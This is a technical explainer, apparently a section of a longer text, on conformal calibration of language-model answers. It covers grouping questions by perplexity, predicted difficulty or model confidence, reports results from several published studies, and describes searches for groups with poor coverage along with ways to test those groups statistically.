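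Like any guarantee from a numerical feature, this one still holds only on average. Bins can give a direct guarantee for, say, everyone with fewer than 1,000 views, but they need more data. If 1.5% of subjects have fewer than 100 views, a calibration set of 500 would contain seven or eight of them, too few for a finite threshold at a 90% target. Bins also create jumps, so people with 999 and 1,001 views can get quite different filters.

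The regression of Gibbs and colleagues can include both an indicator for each of two or three wide bins and the logarithm as a feature. Coverage then holds in each bin, and the threshold can still change gradually within it. With only a few hundred graded answers, two wide bins and a logarithm are more realistic than the five groups in the biography experiment.

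## Question perplexity and predicted difficulty

Question perplexity and predicted difficulty apply to any question, even one like "What is 17% of 250?", which has no subject whose page views a system could look up. Question perplexity measures how unpredictable the question's wording is, and predicted difficulty estimates the chance that the model will answer it wrong.

### Computing the perplexity of a question

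A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a question with T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_before t)),

where the sum runs over the tokens. Suppose a model splits "Who directed Alien?" into four tokens:

| Token | Probability given the earlier tokens |
|---|---|
| Who | 0.02 |
| directed | 0.01 |
| Alien | 0.005 |
| ? | 0.5 |

The probabilities multiply to 0.0000005, so the perplexity is 0.0000005^(−1/4) = 38. On average, predicting the next token of this question is as hard as choosing among 38 equally likely tokens.

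The question's perplexity doesn't depend on the answer. It is 38 whether the model, after reading the question, gives "Ridley Scott" a probability of 0.95 or 0.05. The system can compute the perplexity of the model's own answer only after answering. If the confidence score also uses the answer's token probabilities, groups based on the answer's perplexity are endogenous.

The perplexity of the correct answer is also a different quantity, and using it to form groups would be leakage. *ComparisonQA* (2024) measures a model's uncertainty by its perplexity for the correct statement, which is reasonable for analyzing a benchmark. It therefore matters which text a perplexity figure refers to. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that perplexity differs little between easy and hard questions, except that the hard ones have more very high values. Those figures apparently describe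 the models' responses, so they are not evidence about the wording of questions.

A team can compute question perplexity with the deployed model or with a fixed open model. One reason to use an open model is that proprietary models often don't provide the necessary probabilities. A fixed model also keeps each question in the same group when the deployed model changes, although wording that has high perplexity under one model may not have high perplexity under another.

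### What else changes perplexity

A typing error can greatly change a question's perplexity. If someone types "direcetd" instead of "directed", the model might split the word into two tokens with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.05. The perplexity of the whole question then rises from 38 to 83, although the model probably still answers it correctly.

Predictable text, by contrast, lowers perplexity. Adding an instruction of four tokens, each with probability 0.9, lowers the perplexity of the original question from 38 to 6.5. The same instruction lowers perplexity more for a short question than for a long one, so it can reverse their ranking. A team should therefore leave fixed instructions out of the calculation.

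Question length also affects perplexity. The opening words are hard to predict because little or nothing comes before them, while later words often follow from the context. A long exam question with a paragraph of background can therefore have lower perplexity than a four-word question, even if it is much harder to answer.

Rare names raise perplexity, which helps predict difficulty if the model also knows little about the people or things they refer to. But an obscure film whose title is an ordinary word may not raise it. Perplexity also depends on the language of the question, partly because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

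Memorized benchmark questions are a particular problem for calibration. A question that the model saw during training will have low perplexity, and the model may have seen its answer too. If the calibration set comes from a public benchmark, its low-perplexity group may consist largely of such questions. In use, that group would instead contain commonly phrased questions whose answers the model has not memorized. The calibration and new questions would no longer be exchangeable, and the group's threshold would probably be too loose.

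A paraphrase can also move a question between groups. With a cut point at a perplexity of 50, the correctly spelled question about *Alien* falls in the low group and the misspelled one in the high group, so the same request can get two different thresholds. The guarantee still holds for each group if calibration questions contain typing errors and odd phrasings as often as new questions do. If someone has edited the calibration questions, the high-perplexity ones may be mainly questions with rare names, while the high-perplexity new questions also include easy ones with typing errors.

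### Whether perplexity predicts errors

The best direct evidence suggests that question perplexity predicts errors only weakly. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested it on three small models with trivia questions, science questions and school math problems. They measured its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got wrong has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen one it got right. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 across all models and datasets, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

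These are the AUROC values for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B:

| Measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the question | 0.591 | 0.601 | 0.540 |
| Sum of −log p over the question's tokens | 0.593 | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Perplexity of the model's answer | 0.751 | 0.715 | 0.655 |

These AUROC values translate roughly into error rates for two groups of questions, split at the median score. If the model gets half the questions wrong and the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.591 would mean an error rate of about 56% in the high-perplexity half and 44% in the low-perplexity half. An AUROC of 0.751, the value for the answer's perplexity on TriviaQA, would mean about 68% and 32%.

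The figures for questions were computed with a fixed instruction included, so perplexity on the question alone might do somewhat better or worse. Question perplexity did no better on two harder benchmarks. For Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, its AUROC was 0.524 on SimpleQA and 0.541 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

On GSM8K, the sum predicted errors about as well as the perplexity of the model's answer. Unlike perplexity, the sum grows with the length of the question, and longer math problems probably need more steps. Chen and colleagues did not test length alone, so a plain token count might do just as well.

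No published study appears to have measured conformal coverage across groups based on question perplexity alone. Even if perplexity predicts errors only weakly, coverage could still differ between groups, because it also depends on how many errors pass the filter. A team with a graded test set could check this without any new grading by computing each question's perplexity, grouping the questions by it, and running the shuffle test on coverage under a single threshold.

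### Where a difficulty rating can come from

#### Human grade levels

Exam questions often come with a school grade or level, and some MMLU subject names include one, such as "high school biology" and "college medicine". No language model influenced these levels, so they are not endogenous. But they describe what is hard for students, which may differ from what is hard for a model. A model may recall an advanced definition from a textbook and fail on a simple question about a diagram it can't see. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no grade level, so a program would have to predict one.

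#### Another model's score

A second model's confidence in its own answer to the same question can serve as the difficulty rating. This requires one more model call per question, but no training. The rating is useful only if the same questions are difficult for both models, and Azizi found that this is often the case. Across 2,104 questions, pairs of small models had matching results 81% of the time, meaning that the right answer appeared among both models' samples or neither's. If their results had been unrelated, they would have matched 50% to 53% of the time.

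The same overlap limits which errors the second model can help detect. If both models learned the same false claim, both may assign it high confidence, and the question will be rated easy. Separate thresholds for easy and hard questions will then not help catch the mistake.

#### A predictor trained on separate data

A team can train a program on graded questions to predict where the model will fail, then calibrate on a separate set of questions. The risk index of Noh and colleagues is a related but simpler method that uses hand-written rules.

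Azizi trained a classifier on question embeddings and simple text features to predict whether 50 sampled answers would include the right one. In the group it predicted to be answerable, average coverage was 0.74, higher than the 0.65 for all questions but still far below the target of 0.9.

Azizi's theorem explains the shortfall. Let ρ be the share of questions in the predicted-answerable group for which the model never sampled the right answer. No threshold can cover those questions, so coverage in the group is at most 1 − ρ. The theorem also guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α − ρ. With a 90% target (α = 0.10) and ρ = 0.20, coverage is between 0.70 and 0.80. The remedy is a better classifier or a better set of samples.

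The 0.74 is also an average over a favorable selection of 78 of the 120 evaluations. It leaves out those in which the classifier's AUROC on the calibration questions was below 0.55 or all questions had the same label. The average AUROC among the rest was 0.67. The embeddings and text features thus give a usable but modest prediction, and in some settings almost none.

#### Disagreement among samples

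A model that gives ten different answers to the same question is probably guessing. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) clusters sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the clusters. On TriviaQA, an adjusted version of this score had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for a score based on token probabilities.

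However, a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. In an invented example from the same work, a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and gives "Sydney" nine times. The disagreement score is 0.55, below the cutoff of 0.58, so without the adjustment the system would return the wrong answer. The adjustment raises the score to 0.62 because the cluster looks unstable, and the system withholds the answer. If all ten samples had been "Sydney", the disagreement would have been zero and the adjustment would have had nothing to increase. Grouping questions by disagreement would put such a question with the easy ones.

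This grouping is endogenous when the confidence score is also based on how many resampled answers agree, as in Mohri and Hashimoto's claim filter. The grouping overlaps much less with a score from a separate verifier model, such as the one Ye and colleagues used.

#### The deployed model's own confidence

The difficulty rating that needs the least extra computation is the deployed model's confidence, which the system computes anyway. The system can also ask the model beforehand whether it is able to answer. Chen and colleagues average the probability of "Yes" over several layers and tokens as the model reads the question. For Qwen2.5-14B, this gave an AUROC of 0.719 on TriviaQA and 0.668 on GSM8K, both well above question perplexity, and took at most about 0.3 seconds per question.

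Such self-assessment can also be misleading. On TruthfulQA, the probability of "Yes" read from Phi-3-mini's last layer had an AUROC of 0.396, meaning that it tended to be higher for questions the model got wrong than for those it got right.

A confidence rating also depends on the prompt. Salem and colleagues set a threshold with one prompt and then asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering. Its error rate on the questions it answered rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, but the same change lowered the error rate for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. A team that groups questions by confidence therefore has to rebuild the groups and recalibrate after changing the prompt.

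### What happens when hard questions become more common

Salem and colleagues ran the most informative experiments on difficulty groups, using the ARC science questions. As in their tests of domain labels, they control the error rate among answered questions rather than coverage. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 300 and gets 60 of those wrong. Its error rate among answered questions is 60/300 = 20%. If unanswered questions count as successes, its coverage is 940/1,000 = 94%. The system would then meet a 90% coverage target but have twice the error rate that a 10% limit allows.

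*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and argues that the probability of being right when the system answers is more useful, because users can see whether it answered.

In these experiments, the model chooses one of four options, and the uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that option. The system answers if the score is at or below a threshold. Calibration tries 100 candidate thresholds and picks the highest one for which a 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is at most 10%.

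Salem and colleagues sorted questions into easy, medium and hard by splitting the model's own uncertainty score at its 33rd and 67th percentiles. The calibration set had equal numbers from each group. They changed the test set to 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy questions, and counted in how many of 500 random trials the error rate exceeded 10%. They repeated the experiment with difficulty based on a different model's score, using Llama's score for Qwen, and Qwen's score for Llama and Gemma.

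These are the shares of trials that exceeded the error budget:

| Model | Own score: one threshold | Own score: separate thresholds | Another model's score: one threshold | Another model's score: separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

The method is designed so that at most 5% of trials exceed the budget. Separate thresholds met this target for Qwen and Llama under both definitions of difficulty, but did not meet it for Gemma under either definition.

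#### How to read the 47%

The single threshold exceeded the budget in 9% to 11% of trials even when the test set had the same mix of questions as the calibration set. One likely reason is that the two sets were halves of the same 1,172 questions, so when more of the easier questions land in the calibration half, more of the harder ones are left for the test half.

The 47% also measures only how often the error rate exceeded 10%, not by how much. For Qwen, the average error rate rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, so close to the limit that almost half the trials exceeded it. For Llama, it rose from 6.7% to 8.6%. Salem and colleagues don't report average error rates for the version that uses another model's difficulty score, so the size of the excess there is unknown.

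An invented example shows why the average rises at all. Suppose one threshold has these results:

| Difficulty | Share answered | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 1% |
| Medium | 95% | 5% |
| Hard | 60% | 18% |

The error rate among answered questions is 6.5% with equal numbers from each group and 9.1% with the changed mix. Nothing has changed within any group, and people asking hard questions face an 18% error rate with both mixes.

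The experiment shows that a threshold chosen to control the average error rate is sensitive to the mix of questions. It deliberately changed that mix, so the calibration and test questions were no longer exchangeable and the single threshold's guarantee did not apply. The results therefore do not show that the conformal guarantee failed. Thresholds that keep the error rate within the allowed limit in every group also do so for any mixture of those groups, as long as the distribution of questions within each group stays the same.

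Salem and colleagues also measured the gap between groups more directly, by recording how often the error rate exceeded 10% in the group where this happened most. With a single threshold, it did so in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and whether the mix had changed.

#### Why Gemma's result changed most

Gemma exceeded the budget in only 15% of trials when its own score defined difficulty, but in 39% when Qwen's score did. The 15% is probably low because the single threshold let Gemma answer only 29% of the questions to begin with, nearly all of them in its own easy group, the third on which it was most confident. Adding questions on which Gemma was unsure mostly added unanswered questions, and the average error rate among its answers hardly changed, from 5.4% to 5.1%.

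Gemma's confidence was high on some questions that were hard for Qwen, so Gemma answered them and made more mistakes. For Gemma, the endogenous grouping made a single threshold look safer than it was. For Qwen, it made the threshold look less safe than it was, with 47% of trials over budget when questions were grouped by Qwen's own score and 31% when they were grouped by Llama's.

The two definitions differed more sharply in an extreme version of the test, in which Salem and colleagues calibrated only on easy questions and tested only on hard ones. When difficulty was defined by the model's own score, the system answered none of the hard questions and so made no errors. This was almost inevitable, because every hard question had a higher uncertainty score than every easy one. When difficulty came from another model's score, Qwen answered some of the hard questions and got 23.3% of those wrong.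 When they calibrated on hard questions and tested on easy ones, the system answered nothing, although with a threshold calibrated on easy questions it would have answered all of them with an error rate of 0.8%.

#### What the independent score does and does not settle

When difficulty was taken from another model, the single threshold failed often for all three models, so the problem doesn't come only from building the groups out of the thresholded score. This is better evidence than the 47%, but the second score isn't fully independent. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that it still comes from a model and leave human grade levels for later work. Azizi found agreement between models, which suggests that both models share some errors, and the second model's score would hide those errors.

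ARC had only one domain, so difficulty was the only real grouping in the experiment. The results therefore can't show whether grouping by difficulty works better than grouping by topic, or whether a difficulty gap would remain among questions on the same topic. All 500 trials also draw on the same questions, so small differences, such as 36% versus 39%, may not hold for another benchmark.

### What separate thresholds cost

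Salem and colleagues don't report how many questions plain separate thresholds left unanswered when the mix changed. They do report it for their full method, which adds fallback to broader groups and a correction for testing several groups at once. These are the results without any change in the mix:

| Model | Answered: one threshold | Answered: full method | Error rate: one threshold | Error rate: full method |
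|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Out of 1,000 questions, Qwen with a single threshold gives about 790 right answers and 59 wrong ones. With the full method, it gives about 469 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so avoiding 50 wrong answers means losing about 320 right ones. The 1.8% error rate is also far below the 10% budget, so much of this loss comes from the method being stricter than the budget requires, not from any need to protect the hard group. Without the correction for multiple groups, Qwen answered 58.4% of the questions with an error rate of 2.6%.

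After the shift toward hard questions, the full method answered 35% of the questions with Qwen, 30% with Llama and 8% with Gemma.

#### A single stricter threshold does as well

A system that answers fewer questions will usually make fewer mistakes, with or without groups. Salem and colleagues tested this by choosing a single threshold that answered the same share of questions as their full method. They then compared how often the error rate in the worst group exceeded 10%:

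| Model and test mix | Share answered | One stricter threshold | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 47.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 47.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B, unchanged | 8.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, more hard questions | 35.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, more hard questions | 30.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, more hard questions | 7.9% | 8.6% | 5.4% |

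The two approaches differ noticeably only for Gemma with more hard questions. Salem and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement over the ordinary single threshold came from answering fewer questions. Setting the single threshold in this comparison required knowing how many questions the full method would answer, so it is not a ready-made alternative. The groups still helped to find a safe cutoff.

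### When the groups and the threshold use the same score

The close match in the last table is expected because the groups and the threshold are based on the same score. Qwen answers 85% of the questions when a single threshold is set at about the 85th percentile of the uncertainty score. It therefore answers every easy and medium question and a little over half of the hard ones.

Separate thresholds can only change where the system stops answering within each group. If errors become more common as uncertainty rises, the hard group needs a much stricter threshold, and there may be none that meets the budget. The system then answers the easy questions, perhaps some of the medium ones, and no hard ones. Apart from the fallback, this is the same as using one stricter threshold for all questions.

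If the hard group does get a usable threshold, the system can behave oddly, declining a medium question but answering a hard one on which the model is less confident. For example, if the medium group's threshold is at the 50th percentile of uncertainty and the hard group's is at the 70th, the system declines a medium question at the 60th percentile but answers a hard one at the 68th.

Difficulty ratings from another source, such as another model, can separate questions that have the same uncertainty score. With separate thresholds, the system can then answer the question the other model found easy and decline the one it found hard, which no single threshold on the original score could do. An equal-share comparison using another model's ratings would show whether this brings a real benefit, but Salem and colleagues report that comparison only for groups based on the model's own score.

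Whether a system should be stricter or looser with low-confidence questions also depends on what it guarantees. To limit errors among answered questions, it has to be stricter. A claim filter that counts blank answers as covered can be looser, because a group with many blanks has more coverage than it needs. Candidate sets need a looser threshold for these questions because the set has to include a right answer, and all the answers may have poor scores. A team therefore can't apply a result about difficulty groups from one kind of system to another.

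Ye and colleagues used the verifier's loss both to group GSM8K problems by difficulty and to set the threshold for candidate sets. Their results show how large a coverage gap a shared score can create. At a 90% target, a single threshold had coverage of 90.4% overall but only 56.4% in the worst of the five groups. That group contained a fifth of the problems and accounted for about 0.2 × 43.6 = 8.7 of the 9.6 percentage points of misses. At an 80% target, coverage in the worst group dropped to 18%.

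A threshold that varied with the average loss raised the worst group's coverage to 86.4% at the 90% target, with an average of 1.5 answers per set in the smallest version. The much simpler rule of returning only the top-ranked answer to every problem did just as well, with coverage of 96.4% overall and 86.5% in the worst group. So the right answer was ranked first in most of the worst group's problems, but the single threshold had often excluded it.

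The difficulty groups were more useful on TriviaQA, where using the hard-or-easy label covered 69% of the hard group, again with about one answer per question on average, compared with 56% for the top-ranked answer alone. Before crediting a difficulty grouping with an improvement, a team should compare it with returning the top-ranked answer or, if the system can decline to answer, with a single threshold set so that the system answers the same number of questions.

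## Letting the data propose the groups

To group questions by topic, language or popularity, a team must first suspect that these properties matter. Cherian and colleagues, for instance, chose their features before calibrating. A team can instead search graded answers for groups in which a single threshold fails, which may uncover a weakness nobody suspected. But because the search uses the grades, the team cannot simply reuse the same answers to set thresholds for the groups it finds.

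### Searching for the region with the worst coverage

Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, describe a search for "worst-slab" coverage. A slab is the part of a feature space that lies between two parallel planes. The search needs a list of numbers x for each test question, such as its embedding, a record of whether each output was right, and a minimum share δ of the questions that a slab must contain. It then takes these steps:

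1. Draw a random direction v, which turns each question into a single number, v·x.
2. Sort the questions by this number.
3. Among all intervals containing at least a share δ of the questions, find the one with the lowest coverage.
4. Repeat for 1,000 directions and report the lowest coverage found.

This is an audit, so it sets no thresholds. Its guarantee concerns how far observed coverage can be from true coverage in any slab it considers. If the thresholds were set without the n test questions, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) the difference is at most a constant times

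√((r log n + t)/(δn)).

Here r measures how rich the search is. It cannot exceed either the number of features or the base-2 logarithm of the number of directions (about 10 for 1,000 directions). Trying more directions or allowing smaller slabs therefore makes the results less reliable.

The lowest coverage found is still biased downward. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, avoid this by finding the worst slab on 25% of the test data and measuring its coverage on the other 75%. With 2,000 test questions and δ = 0.1, the slab contains about 150 of the 1,500 questions used to measure coverage, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points when true coverage is 0.90. Romano and colleagues caution that good coverage in the chosen slab does not imply good coverage everywhere.

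Embeddings make this caution more important. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.12 with any given direction. If coverage changes along one direction, every slab in the search will therefore mix well-covered and badly covered questions. Compressing the embedding to 32 dimensions raises the best similarity to a little over 0.5. The experiments in both papers used simulated data, images and protein measurements, so they don't show how well the search works on language-model answers.

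A decision tree searches for simpler regions by trying every split of the form "is this feature above this value?" and keeping the one that best separates right from wrong outputs. It then repeats the process inside each resulting group until the groups reach a minimum size. A final group might be "answers of more than 200 words about people with fewer than 1,000 page views". The tree gives no coverage guarantee by itself, but the usual guarantee for separate thresholds applies if the team calibrates each group on answers not used to grow the tree.

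### Learning a partition from the scores

*Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) uses conformity scores to divide all questions into groups that need different thresholds, whereas a search for the worst region uses only whether outputs were right under one threshold. The method takes as input the features and scores of the calibration questions, the number of groups m, and a type of classifier, such as a neural network.

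The method alternates between two steps. The first keeps the groups fixed and moves each group's threshold toward the 90% point of that group's scores. The second keeps the thresholds fixed and trains the classifier to send each question to the group whose threshold gives the lowest expected pinball loss.

Suppose the current thresholds are 0.50 and 0.80, and that among questions of a certain kind, 60% have a score of 0.40 and 40% have a score of 0.60. With α = 0.1, the average losses are

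0.6 × 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.042 for the threshold of 0.50, and

0.6 × 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.032 for the threshold of 0.80.

These questions therefore belong in the group with the 0.80 threshold. The classifier has to learn this from the features because a new question has no score yet. It gives each question a probability of belonging to each group, and the system draws the group at random from those probabilities, so the same question can get a different threshold when someone asks it again.

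Kiyani and colleagues fit the groups and the thresholds on the same calibration data. The exact guarantee for separate thresholds therefore doesn't apply, and even overall coverage is only approximately on target. Their theorem limits the average squared distance between each question's coverage and the target. It assumes that questions are independent and scores are smoothly distributed, so it doesn't apply to a confidence score that only counts how many of five resampled answers contain a claim.

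The limit on the squared distance has three parts. The first shrinks with more data but grows with the number of groups and the complexity of the classifier. The second shrinks as the number of groups rises, and the third reflects patterns that the classifier cannot represent. For 1,000 calibration answers and eight groups, the first part alone is at least 4.7, but the squared distance can never exceed 0.81 with a 90% target. The theorem therefore shows which choices help, but at the size of most language-model datasets its limit is too large to be a useful guarantee.

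Even when the average error is small, coverage can fail in particular groups. If the average squared distance is p, coverage in a group that makes up a share δ of questions can miss the target by up to √(p/δ). With p = 0.0009, a typical miss of 3 points, coverage in a group containing a tenth of the questions could be off by up to √(0.0009/0.1), or about 9.5 points.

The experiments are more encouraging. In one simulation, ten yes-or-no features affected how noisy the outcomes were. Kiyani and colleagues gave the regression method of Jung and colleagues the 18 groups defined by nine of these features. The learned partition, which used no group labels, did about as well on those 18 groups and better on the two groups defined by the tenth feature. But it used 50,000 calibration points, far more than most sets of graded answers contain. The other experiments used census records, blurred digits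 and images of cells, and none used language-model answers.

To choose m, Kiyani and colleagues set aside 20% of the calibration data, double m until results on the held-out data get worse, then try values in between. A team that wants an exact guarantee can learn the partition on one set of graded answers and compute the thresholds on another, much as Rubashevskii and colleagues do for their embedding-based filter.

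### Choosing among named attributes

The method in Zhou and Sesia (2024), *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, starts from a list of named attributes and lets the data choose which one needs protection. It needs a calibration set with these attributes recorded and a fixed list of possible answers. For a new multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

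1. Add the question to the calibration set as though option A were correct.
2. Leave out each question in turn, set a single threshold on the rest, and record whether the candidate set for the omitted question contains its answer.
3. For each attribute, find the group with the highest error rate. If the highest of these rates is significantly above α, select that attribute. Otherwise, select none.
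4. Build a candidate set using only the calibration questions that share the new question's value of the selected attribute, or all of them if there is none.
5. Repeat for every other option, then return all the candidates from these sets together with those from the ordinary single-threshold set.

The method runs once for each answer option and returns the candidates from every run. One option is the correct answer, and in that run the method treats the new question exactly like the calibration questions. The output always includes the candidates from that run. The method reports an attribute only if every run selects it, and coverage is then at least 1 − α given the new question's value of that attribute. If the method reports no attribute, the guarantee is marginal. The calibration data need no further split, but the model must be trained on separate data.

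The method can correct undercoverage but cannot shrink the sets of a group with more coverage than it needs, because the output always contains the single-threshold set. It also usually selects the same attribute for every question, because one question among 1,000 hardly changes the error rates.

Zhou and Sesia simulated medical diagnoses for people described by five age groups, four regions and two colors, "Blue" and "Grey". Diagnoses were harder to predict for the Blue group, which made up 10% of the people. Crossing all three attributes gives 40 groups. In the largest experiment, with 1,000 calibration cases, the 20 that are Blue have about five cases each, too few for a finite threshold at a 90% target. The adaptive method consistently selected color and brought the Blue group's coverage to the target, with sets not much larger than those from a single threshold. In the smallest experiment,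 which had only about ten Blue calibration cases, the method often selected no attribute.

The other experiments, on nursery-school applications, criminal records and incomes, didn't involve language-model answers either. The method should suit multiple-choice questions, with attributes such as language and subject, but open-ended answers have no fixed list of options to try.

A claim filter might still use the idea. An answer with 20 claims has about a million possible gradings, but its conformity score depends only on which false claim has the highest confidence, so there are at most 21 possible scores. The filter could run the selection once for each score and apply the strictest resulting threshold. This would probably delete more text, and someone would have to test how much. The closest published experiment on language-model answers is by Liu and Wu. Their algorithm repeatedly corrects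 the worst of 77 stated groups but has no comparable exact guarantee.

### Merging groups with similar scores

Noh and colleagues did use language-model answers to test another way of forming groups from scores. They started with the 24 groups based on their false-claim risk index and summarized each group's conformity scores as a histogram. K-means then sorted the histograms into eight clusters, and all the groups in a cluster shared one threshold.

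The earlier bound for a group whose curve F_g stays close to the pooled curve also applies here, with the cluster's curve F_k as the pooled one. Coverage in the group is at least 1 − α − ε_g, where ε_g is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

ε_g = the maximum over t of |F_g(t) − F_k(t)|.

Noh and colleagues take this bound from work by Gao, Gilbert and Han. It can understate a group's coverage, because the largest gap between the curves may be far from the threshold in use. If the curves differ by 0.06 at a loose threshold but by only 0.02 at the one in use, the bound is 0.84 for a group whose actual coverage is 0.88.

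Merging groups makes their thresholds more stable but gives up the exact guarantee for each group. A cluster of three equally large groups would have about 187 calibration answers instead of 62, which would cut the standard deviation of a group's long-run coverage from about 4 points to about 2. With these figures, merging reduces a group's root-mean-square distance from its target as long as the difference between its curve and the cluster's changes coverage by no more than about 3 points.

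In the experiment, coverage was steadier with the eight shared thresholds, but the groups' averages did not exactly match the target.

It is hard to check whether a particular merger is safe, because ε_g depends on the true curves and we only have the observed ones. With only 62 answers, a group's observed curve typically differs from its true curve by about 11 points where the two are furthest apart. Two groups with identical true curves can look quite different, so a measured gap is a poor estimate of ε_g.

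The histograms also contain the calibration grades. Noh and colleagues don't describe a separate set of answers for the clustering. If the same answers formed the clusters and set the thresholds, groups whose scores were low by chance would tend to cluster together. Pooling them would remove less chance variation than the calculation suggests, and the exact guarantee for each cluster would no longer follow. Clustering on separate answers avoids both problems.

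### Testing groups that a search has found

The more candidates a search tries, the worse the worst one looks by chance. If every candidate group has 100 test answers and a true coverage of 90%, these are the average results for the worst group:

| Independent candidate groups | Average coverage in the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 79% |

Candidate groups in a real search usually overlap, so 1,000 of them behave like a smaller number of independent groups. A comparison with random groups must therefore repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset. Comparing the worst group from a search with one random group of the same size would make almost any search look successful.

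A three-way split avoids this problem. Suppose a team with a 90% coverage target randomly divides 3,000 graded answers into three parts of 1,000.

The team uses the first part to propose the groups. They set a provisional single threshold, then grow a tree that ends in ten groups of about 100 answers each. They may compare thousands of possible splits while growing the tree, but only the ten final groups are used in the next step.

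The team uses the second part to test them, applying the provisional threshold to these new answers and counting the failures in each group. If a group's true coverage is 90%, the chance of 16 or more failures in 100 answers is 4%, so that many failures would be significant at the 5% level. But the chance that at least one of ten such groups has 16 or more is 33%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates, which is ten, so each group's p-value must be at most 0.005. To be confirmed, a group therefore needs at least 19 failures, or coverage of 81% or less. The chance of wrongly confirming any of the ten groups is then below 5%, even if the groups overlap. The team divides by ten rather than by the thousands of splits the tree considered because the second part played no role in the search.

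The correction makes real failures harder to confirm. With 100 test answers per group, a group whose true coverage is 80% has a 64% chance of being confirmed as a failure, and one at 85% has only a 16% chance. With 300 answers per group, the chance for the 80% group rises to about 99%. A team with limited data should therefore propose fewer, larger groups.

The team uses the third part for calibration. If the test confirms one group, the team sets that group's threshold at the 91st smallest score among its roughly 100 members in this part, and computes another threshold from the remaining 900 answers. Both groups then have at least 90% coverage on average over calibration sets, because neither the search nor the test used these answers.

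The order of testing and calibration matters. If the team tested the groups under a threshold from the calibration part and then used that same part to calibrate only the confirmed groups, the calibration grades would have influenced the choice of groups. To calibrate before testing, the team would have to fix thresholds for all ten groups and keep them whatever the test showed.

### Found groups and stated groups

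Groups stated in advance are usually easier to interpret than a slab in embedding space or a group learned by a neural network. Groups found by a tree are also easy to interpret if the tree's features are, and Zhou and Sesia's method keeps the names of the attributes it selects.

Groups found from the data are also less stable than groups chosen in advance. A new sample of graded answers can move their boundaries, and a new version of the model can make them obsolete. Changing the groups is reasonable if the model's weaknesses have changed, but it makes coverage harder to compare over time. If an organization chooses Swahili questions as a group in advance, it can track their coverage through several versions of a model, even if they stop being the weakest group.

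For fairness, a search can find people whom a list of attributes leaves out. But it detects only failures that are large and common enough, and these may not be the ones an organization has a duty to prevent. A slab search with δ = 0.1 can't isolate a group that makes up 2% of questions, however poor its coverage. Zhou and Sesia say their method cannot guarantee equal coverage for all sensitive groups, and its basic version protects at most one attribute at a time. An organization that owes certain groups equal reliability still has to specify those groups itself.

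The failures in a group found by search can include answers that were graded wrongly, so someone should read a sample of those failures before giving the group a separate threshold.

Reading the sample may also suggest a way to describe the slab. If most of its failures are about drug doses, the team can define a group of questions that ask for a dose, write a rule to identify them, and test coverage in the group on fresh answers. If coverage is low there too, the team can calibrate the group separately and tell users what the guarantee covers. If coverage is normal in the group but still low in the slab, the description doesn't capture what makes the slab's questions hard.
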